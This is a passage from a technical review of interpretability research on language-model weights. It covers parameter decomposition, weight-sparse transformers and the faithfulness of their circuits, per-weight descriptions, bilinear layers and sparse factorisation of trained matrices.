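$$u d^\top = \tfrac{1}{2}\,u\,(d + c_1 - c_2)^\top + \tfrac{1}{2}\,u\,(d - c_1 + c_2)^\top$$

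The first piece gives the full output $u$ on a corgi and zero on a poodle, and the second does the reverse. Removing the piece that gives zero doesn't change the output, so this split passes even the adversarial test. With ten corgis and ten poodles in a batch, the frequency penalty again falls from 88 to 69.

The eight pieces of the identity map fail the removal test because they all share two dimensions, whereas each breed here has its own dimension. Testing whether pieces can be removed in any combination therefore rules out some kinds of splitting but not all. The dog split would have less of an advantage with real activations. If the text doesn't mention the breed, the activation vector is just $d$, and the network needs both pieces. If the strength of the "corgi" direction varies, the idle piece no longer gives exactly zero.

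### Components from gradients

In 2025, Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey proposed *local loss landscape decomposition*, which also looks for low-rank components of the weights but starts from gradients. As Bushnaq and colleagues explain, it takes the difference between the network's output and a baseline output, and computes the gradient of this difference with respect to the weights. It then looks for components that can be sparsely combined to rebuild the gradient on each input.

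Gradients are a natural place to look for such components. If a matrix $W$ acts on the activations $x$ of a single token, and the score $s$ depends on $W$ only through the result $h = Wx$, then

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial W} = \frac{\partial s}{\partial h}\, x^\top$$

This is a rank-one matrix that combines the direction the token supplies with the direction the later layers respond to. Components that recur across many inputs may correspond to mechanisms.

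A gradient describes only the effect of very small changes, so it can miss the effect of removing a component entirely. Suppose one component adds 1 to a neuron's input and another subtracts 1.5. The input is −0.5, so the ReLU outputs zero. A slight change to either component leaves the output at zero, so both gradients are zero. But removing the second component raises the output to 1. SPD and VPD would detect this effect because their masks can remove a component completely. APD's estimates also came from gradients, so they could miss it.

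### Do mechanisms add up?

APD, SPD and VPD all assume that a network's mechanisms are vectors that add up to its weights. Braun and colleagues argue that it is natural to look for mechanisms in the weights, because training forms them by repeatedly updating a single vector of weights. That is a fair reason to try the method, but a single training step can change many mechanisms at once, so the way training forms them does not show that the weights can be split into a sum of separate mechanisms.

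Adding components' weights also isn't the same as adding their effects. Suppose that two components each have a weight of 1 in each of two successive layers, with no nonlinearity between them. Either component alone returns its input unchanged, so their separate outputs add up to twice the input. Together they have a weight of 2 in each layer, and the output is four times the input. Half of that output comes from paths that use one component in the first layer and the other in the second. When two components are active on the same input, a reader therefore has to explain these mixed paths as well as label the components. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* acknowledges that a short description of the weights in use is only a proxy for a short description of the computation.

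The methods also assume that each input uses only a few mechanisms. The paper takes this for granted, because a network that used every mechanism on every input would have no separate parts to find. A network may well have some parts that are active on only a few inputs and others that are always active. For the always-active parts, these methods return one large block, like the 50 subcomponents that copied the neurons' outputs. That block was easy to describe, but researchers would need other methods to take apart a block that did something complicated on every input.

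### Removal in any combination

The strict standard for removal is the most debatable of these assumptions. The main argument for it is that a lookup table would pass a weaker standard. Someone could invent a component for each training text that produces the right output on that text, then add an unused component to correct the sum. Each text would need only one component, but none of the components would reflect how the network works. They would usually interfere with each other if switched on together, so they would fail the strict standard.

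It also lets researchers combine explanations. If the components in set $S_1$ explain the output on one text and those in $S_2$ explain it on another, the network made from both sets should still give the right output on both texts. Researchers could then build a general account from many local ones, which is hard to do with attribution graphs.

The standard can be too strict, though. A network in superposition may have thousands of idle circuits that each add a little noise. Suppose 10,000 of them each change a score by 0.001, half upwards and half downwards in no particular pattern. Their effects cancel almost completely, but an adversary that removes all the negative effects leaves a total of 5, which could easily change the output. Most people would still say the network isn't using these circuits. A method that had to pass this test would have to mark many of them as important, making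 the description much longer.

VPD's limits on how precisely the adversary can fit its masks to one text are meant to prevent this. During training, the masks carry over from one batch to the next, with only three small adjustments per batch. In tests of a finished decomposition, the adversary can make more adjustments but must use the same mask values of $r$ for every text in a batch. Under these limits, it gains little from noise that happens to line up on one text and much more from faults that recur across many.

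Rank-one subcomponents can also make the standard stricter than intended. Suppose a mechanism consists of two subcomponents whose effects cancel on some input, with one adding 1 to a score and the other subtracting 1. The network doesn't need the mechanism on that input, since removing all of it would change nothing. But the masks can remove one subcomponent and keep the other, which changes the score, so both count as important. Grouping the subcomponents during training might avoid this, but VPD groups them only after training.

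The researchers don't claim to know how much robustness a decomposition needs. They suggest considering which components someone might realistically remove. For example, someone erasing a model's knowledge of biology needs the remaining components to work on other subjects, but can tolerate a few odd failures. This approach seems sensible for editing a model, but is less reassuring for the kind of safety claim Elhage and colleagues had in mind, that a model will never do certain things. The rare combinations that a practical test ignores could include the dangerous ones.

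## Sparse weights, by training or by factorisation

A rank-one subcomponent usually reads from every dimension of its input vector and writes to every dimension of its output vector. So even if few subcomponents matter on a given token, it can be hard to work out how they affect one another. Some researchers therefore try to find units that each have only a few connections.

With *sparse activations*, few units are active on each input. With *sparse weights*, each unit has few connections, whatever the input. Suppose a layer of 1,000 units feeds into another layer of 1,000, and 10 units in each layer are active on any input:

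| | Connections between active units on one input | Connections in total |
|---|---|---|
| Every unit connects to every later unit | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| Each later unit has five inputs | at most 50 | 5,000 |

Sparse activations shorten the explanation of what a network does on a single input. But other inputs activate other units, so a general explanation may still need all million connections. If the weights are sparse, with only five incoming connections per unit, there are 5,000 connections in total. Each later unit is also easier to explain fully. If the five units feeding into it are either on or off, they have 32 possible combinations, which fit in a table. With sparse activations alone, there are about $10^{23}$ ways to choose 10 active units out of 1,000.

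### Training with most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code while holding most of the weights at zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with all the weights and gradually kept fewer, until only about one in 1,000 was nonzero in their sparsest models. They also made the activations mildly sparse, with about one in four nonzero.

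They then looked for the circuit, or part of a model, that performs each of 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two next tokens. A circuit's nodes are very small parts, such as a single neuron or one channel of an attention head, and its edges are the nonzero weights between them.

To find a circuit, they learned an on-off mask for the nodes. A node that is off stays at its average activation over the training text, so it can't carry information about the prompt. They minimised the task loss plus a penalty for circuit size. The usual target was a task loss of 0.15, which means a probability of about 86 percent for the right token.

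Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than circuits with the same task loss in a dense model that predicted Python code equally well. Removing only a circuit's nodes from the sparse model severely harmed its performance on the task, so the model depends on them.

### Closing a string and counting brackets

One circuit decides whether a Python string should end with a single or a double quote. It has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and works in two steps:

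1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron responds to an opening quote of either kind. Another is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening quote, and copies the second neuron's signal from there to the last token. A positive signal favors a double quote and a negative one favors a single quote.

The two neurons and two attention channels in this circuit have 41 edges to the rest of the model, including the circuit's nine. That is few enough that a reader might find the circuit from the weights alone, without choosing a task first.

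Other circuits are harder to find this way. One that counts how deeply a list is nested uses six channels with 283 edges, and components that the explanation leaves out add another 1,217 edges. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could easily trace this circuit without data from the task. They interpreted three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day.

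The nesting circuit shows that such an explanation can predict new behaviour. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over the text so far, and a later head checks whether the average is above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. In ten tokens, a flat list with one open bracket gives 0.1 and a nested list with two gives 0.2, so the model can tell them apart. But a nested list with two open brackets in 40 tokens gives only 0.05, so the model should mistake it for a flat one. The complete model made this mistake on long lists. It also closed a flat list with two brackets when a comment before the list contained unmatched open brackets. These results are better evidence for the explanation than a low loss on the prompts used to find the circuit.

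### The price of sparsity

For a model of a given size, making the weights sparser gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both, partly because each unit then has fewer nonzero weights on average. If a model has a million nonzero weights, for example, going from 10,000 units to 100,000 reduces the average from 100 per unit to 10. The wider model is easier to trace, but it has ten times as many units to label.

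Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Their sparse models also take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability. The researchers think better methods could reduce the compute needed, but they don't expect sparse models of this kind ever to be as efficient as dense ones. In the circuits for more complex tasks, some nodes still have several roles, and some concepts are spread over several nodes.

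### Small circuits that give the wrong explanation

In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the experiment with models trained on simple stories. On two of three tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model. On the third, only some of them did, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked readable, but several tests suggested they did not match what the complete models were doing.

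In one test, the model had to continue a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name, a nonsense rule it had no reason to learn. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed the rule more than 95 percent of the time. The task was harder than choosing the correct pronoun, which needed a circuit of about 10 nodes, but the result shows that pruning can find mechanisms the model doesn't use.

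Another test used sentences with two people, in which the final pronoun should match the first person. Every example used for pruning had one male and one female, so a circuit could succeed by matching the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. The second rule always fails when both people have the same gender. The complete model gave the correct pronoun a probability of 0.81 in those cases, so it can't have relied on that rule. Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random settings, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero when both people had the same gender.

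Parts of a circuit also changed their roles, so labels for those parts based on the circuit would be wrong for the complete model. In the complete model, one attention head attended strongly to the person's name. In the pruned circuit, it attended equally to every token and still worked, because the remaining nodes carried a signal only at names. Another node was positive on male names in the complete model but negative on female names in the circuit.

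The normalisation step before the output explains some of these errors. It rescales the residual stream to a standard size, so pruning can strengthen a weak signal. Suppose 20 nodes each add 1 in the direction of the right answer, and everything else in the stream has length 100. The signal makes up about 0.2 of the total length. If pruning keeps two of the nodes and reduces everything else to length 5, the share rises to 0.37, even though 90 percent of the signal is gone. When Drori fixed the scaling at its original values, the circuits became much larger. Their performance on same-gender sentences improved in one model but worsened in another, so fixing the scaling isn't a complete solution.

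The results count against the pruning method more than against sparse training. They don't directly show that the earlier Python circuits are wrong, because Drori set removed nodes to zero instead of their average. Zeros gave smaller circuits, but Drori later suspected that averages would have been more faithful, though they would have added about 100 nodes to the circuit for matching a pronoun to a name. The correct predictions about long lists are a good reason to trust the nesting circuit in particular, but a small circuit with a low task loss isn't enough evidence by itself.

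A researcher who works on parameter decomposition offers a further explanation in the comments. In a large network, a search can remove nodes whose effects happen to cancel, leaving a few nodes that give any desired answer. The researcher recommends testing circuits by removing random or adversarially chosen sets of the other nodes, as SPD and VPD do for subcomponents.

### Describing weights one at a time

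In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) ask whether one short description can identify all the text on which a single weight matters. They do this without choosing a task or pruning a circuit.

They set the weight to zero and measure how much the model's prediction changes at each token. They take the tokens that account for 90 percent of the total change and show them to a language model, with eight tokens of context on each side. The language model proposes up to 100 descriptions, each with a short Python function that tests whether the description applies to a given token.

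To check a description, they remove the weight everywhere and restore it only where the function is true. *Recovery* is the share of the lost performance that this brings back. They then restore the weight only where the function is false, which gives the *inverse*. The score is

$$\min(\text{recovery},\; 1 - \text{inverse})$$

and a description passes if it scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of all tokens. For example, suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.001. If restoring it where the description applies leaves an increase of 0.0001, the recovery is 0.9. If restoring it everywhere else leaves 0.0008, the inverse is 0.2. The score is 0.8, so the description passes. A function that is true on a random half of the text would score about 0.5.

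They sampled nonzero weights from the MLP layers of two sparse and two dense models. The abstract reports that 12 to 31 percent of the weights in sparse models have a suitable description. The detailed results vary with the strictness of the test:

| Model | Text used to write the description | New text | Reliably above 0.75 on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
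| Sparse, trained on stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

None of the columns matches the range in the abstract, and the strictest test gives lower figures. Sparse models still do better in every column. The most informative comparison is between the two models trained on stories, which share an architecture. The choice of language model changed the rates by up to 30 percentage points but not their order.

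About a quarter of the weights with the largest effects in the sparse models passed the strict test. One weight mattered almost only at the Python words "import" and "from". Some weights failed because of limits in the descriptions. For a weight that stops the model from closing a string too early, functions that used only the current token scored no better than −0.98, while functions that could also use the eight previous tokens reached 0.83.

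The paper counts zero weights as explained, because they do nothing, and concludes that the great majority of parameters in these models can be explained. This is true but not very informative, because a reader only has to understand the nonzero weights, and at least 85 percent of those fail the strict test. The descriptions also cover only when a weight matters, not what it does in those cases.

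Describing a neuron's weights can add detail to its label. One neuron seems to detect digits, but its nine nonzero input weights include separate ones for numbers with one, two and three digits. A reader who wants this detail must learn up to nine descriptions instead of one.

### Bilinear layers

A different design makes the interactions explicit without requiring sparse weights. In an ordinary MLP layer, the effect of one input on the output depends on the state of each neuron's nonlinear function. A *bilinear layer* has no such function. Each unit takes two linear readings of the input and multiplies them. If unit $i$ reads along $w_i$ and $v_i$ and contributes to an output with weight $u_i$, the output is

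$$y = \sum_i u_i\,(w_i \cdot x)(v_i \cdot x) = x^\top Q\,x, \qquad Q = \sum_i u_i\, w_i v_i^\top$$

The matrix $Q$ gives the contribution of every pair of inputs, and it stays the same for all text. For example, suppose one unit computes $(x_1 + x_2)^2$ and another computes $(x_1 - x_2)^2$, with output weights of ¼ and −¼. Each unit responds to a mixture of the two inputs, but their combined output is $x_1 x_2$. If the inputs are 0 or 1, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, which we can work out from the weights alone.

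Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim count a 2024 analysis of bilinear layers by Pearce and colleagues among the methods that extract circuits from weight matrices. A bilinear layer can still have many interactions to list. With 768 inputs, each output has 295,296 distinct coefficients for products of two inputs. Linear algebra can rewrite these products as a sum of at most 768 squared terms, each measuring the input along one of a set of perpendicular directions, which helps if only a few terms are large. Two bilinear layers in a row involve products of up to four inputs, so the description grows quickly with depth.

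### Whether a sparse model can explain a dense one

Both designs require training a special model, but the models people use are dense. A dense model may do the same task in a different way, so a clear explanation of the sparse model might not apply to the dense one.

One of several replies from Gao and colleagues is to train the sparse model alongside a dense one, with *bridges* that translate between the two models' activations before each layer. During training, some layers run in one model and some in the other, and the loss penalises changes in the dense model's predictions. This pushes the sparse model to compute something similar to the dense model at each layer.

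They tested this with a four-layer dense model. In the sparse model, they changed the signal for the type of quote from double to single, and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model's probability of a single quote rose steeply. In a second test, they tried to make the dense model treat a line ending in "return True" like one containing "while True", which needs a colon. The probability of a colon rose, but less. These preliminary results show that the bridge can be used to find a direction with the expected effect in the dense model, but not that the dense model computes it using the same connections as the sparse model.

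Another reply is that sparse and dense models may learn similar mechanisms. Dense models of similar ability also made the mistake on long nested lists, which fits this idea, but they might fail for other reasons. A better test would be to vary text length and the number of open brackets separately, because a model that averages brackets should make errors that depend on the ratio of the two.

To save compute, Gao and colleagues also suggest training a bridged sparse model only on an important subject, such as deception. This could help find mechanisms, but it has the same risk as pruning on sentences with one man and one woman. Several mechanisms may fit the narrow data, and the sparse model might learn one that the dense model doesn't use elsewhere.

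### Factorising a trained matrix

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, start from the dense model itself. Their method, *Sparse Weight Decomposition* (SWD), approximates a weight matrix $W$ by the product of two matrices that are mostly zeros. For an activation vector $h$, written as a row,

$$hW \approx hAB = \sum_i (h \cdot a_i)\, b_i$$

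where $a_i$ is a column of $A$ and $b_i$ is a row of $B$. Each unit $i$ is a rank-one piece, like a subcomponent, but it reads from and writes to only some of the dimensions. Sharing a unit can save many connections, as the single unit for "upper case" did in the earlier example.

The method limits the total number of nonzero entries in $A$ and $B$, and adjusts them in turn to reduce the error on a sample of the model's activations. In GPT-2 small, SWD needed a few thousand tokens to replace one MLP matrix accurately, while transcoders and a modified version of VPD needed about a million. A variant that uses only the weights stayed closer to the original matrix, but its predictions were worse when the factors were very sparse.

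Yan and colleagues then compared circuits for four tasks, using replacements whose losses differed by at most 0.001. SWD needed fewer connections than the other methods both to reproduce the behaviour and to disrupt it. They found the same pattern in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters and in Qwen3.5-27B, though they replaced only one matrix in each model.

Replacing all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small was harder, because the errors accumulated. Further training of the nonzero values repaired much of the damage:

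| Method | Tokens used | Nonzero weights | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWD | 4.2 million | 26.8 million | 3.90 |
| SWD with further training | 20.6 million | 26.8 million | 3.44 |
| Sparse model trained from scratch | 2.9 billion | 26.8 million | 3.45 |

SWD reached the same loss with less than 1 percent of the tokens, though it benefited from GPT-2's original training. Its circuits were about as good as the sparse model's on two tasks and better on the other two. About 68 percent of the weights were zero in both, compared with 99.9 percent in the sparsest models trained on Python.

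Yan and colleagues report 9,208 units across GPT-2's 12 MLP output matrices, or about 767 per matrix. If $A$ and $B$ together have half as many nonzero entries as the original matrix, as in their main comparison, each unit has roughly 1,540 connections, about the same as the 1,536 of an ordinary neuron in GPT-2 small. SWD makes the weights sparser but not the activations, because the units have no threshold and nearly all of them are active to some degree on every token.

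The evidence that the units are meaningful is thin. A language model labelled six units from a circuit for comparing numbers, using each unit's 20 strongest activations in a sample of 2,048 tokens. Four seemed to concern numbers, quantities or measurements. The sample is tiny, and nobody compared the units with random ones or tested the labels on new text. In other experiments, removing one unit strongly changed where an attention head attended. An edit based on another unit raised the score of "down" relative to "left" by about 0.2 after "The opposite of up is", with little effect on seven unrelated prompts. These results show that individual units can affect what the model does, but not that people can understand most of them.

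Yan and colleagues caution against assuming that each unit has one meaning or works independently. The units may also depend on the text sample and the chosen sparsity. They cite *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) for evidence that the exact circuit can change with the pruning threshold and other choices, even when broader summaries of it stay the same.

### Sparse connections between latents

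Transcoders already have sparse activations, so training them to have few connections could provide both kinds of sparsity. Drori tried this on Pythia-70M in *Sparsely connected cross-layer transcoders*. The method learns an on-off mask for every virtual weight between latents, including the latents of SAEs for the attention layers. Two latents are then either connected on all text or never connected, which should remove many interference weights. Training also runs an ordinary version of the dictionaries, which takes the model's real activations as input, and penalises differences between the two versions. This should make the sparse version less likely to learn mechanisms that the model doesn't use.

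Reconstruction improved as Drori allowed more connections, but it remained poor, and many latents never fired. In the version Drori inspected, a typical latent had about 100 connections. Many latents and connections made sense, but Drori doubted that the connections were more informative than the largest virtual weights of ordinary SAEs. Drori expected a clear benefit only with fewer than about 20 connections per latent. The method also takes attention patterns from the original model without explaining them.

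Feature splitting makes this goal harder to reach. If the dictionary has no latent for "animal", a later latent that responds to animals may need hundreds of connections. Drori suggests using Matryoshka SAEs to restore the general latent, but notes that Bushnaq's argument about animals and their attributes may still apply.

*SCALAR* (2025), a benchmark for interactions between SAE latents in small language models, introduces SAEs that share earlier latents with later layers. Only about 25 to 45 percent of the active latents at a layer were new, so a reader could reuse many labels from earlier layers. The benchmark also shows that connection counts can mislead. Adding inactive latents lowers the share of possible connections in use without simplifying anything, while counting total connections favors small dictionaries with dense connections.

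Finding small circuits may not require special training. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the MLP neurons of ordinary language models are as sparse a set of units as SAE latents, and uses them to trace circuits. If this holds widely, researchers could avoid both training a new model and the error introduced by a replacement. But each neuron would still have all its original connections, so a small circuit for one task would not give a short account of what its neurons do elsewhere.
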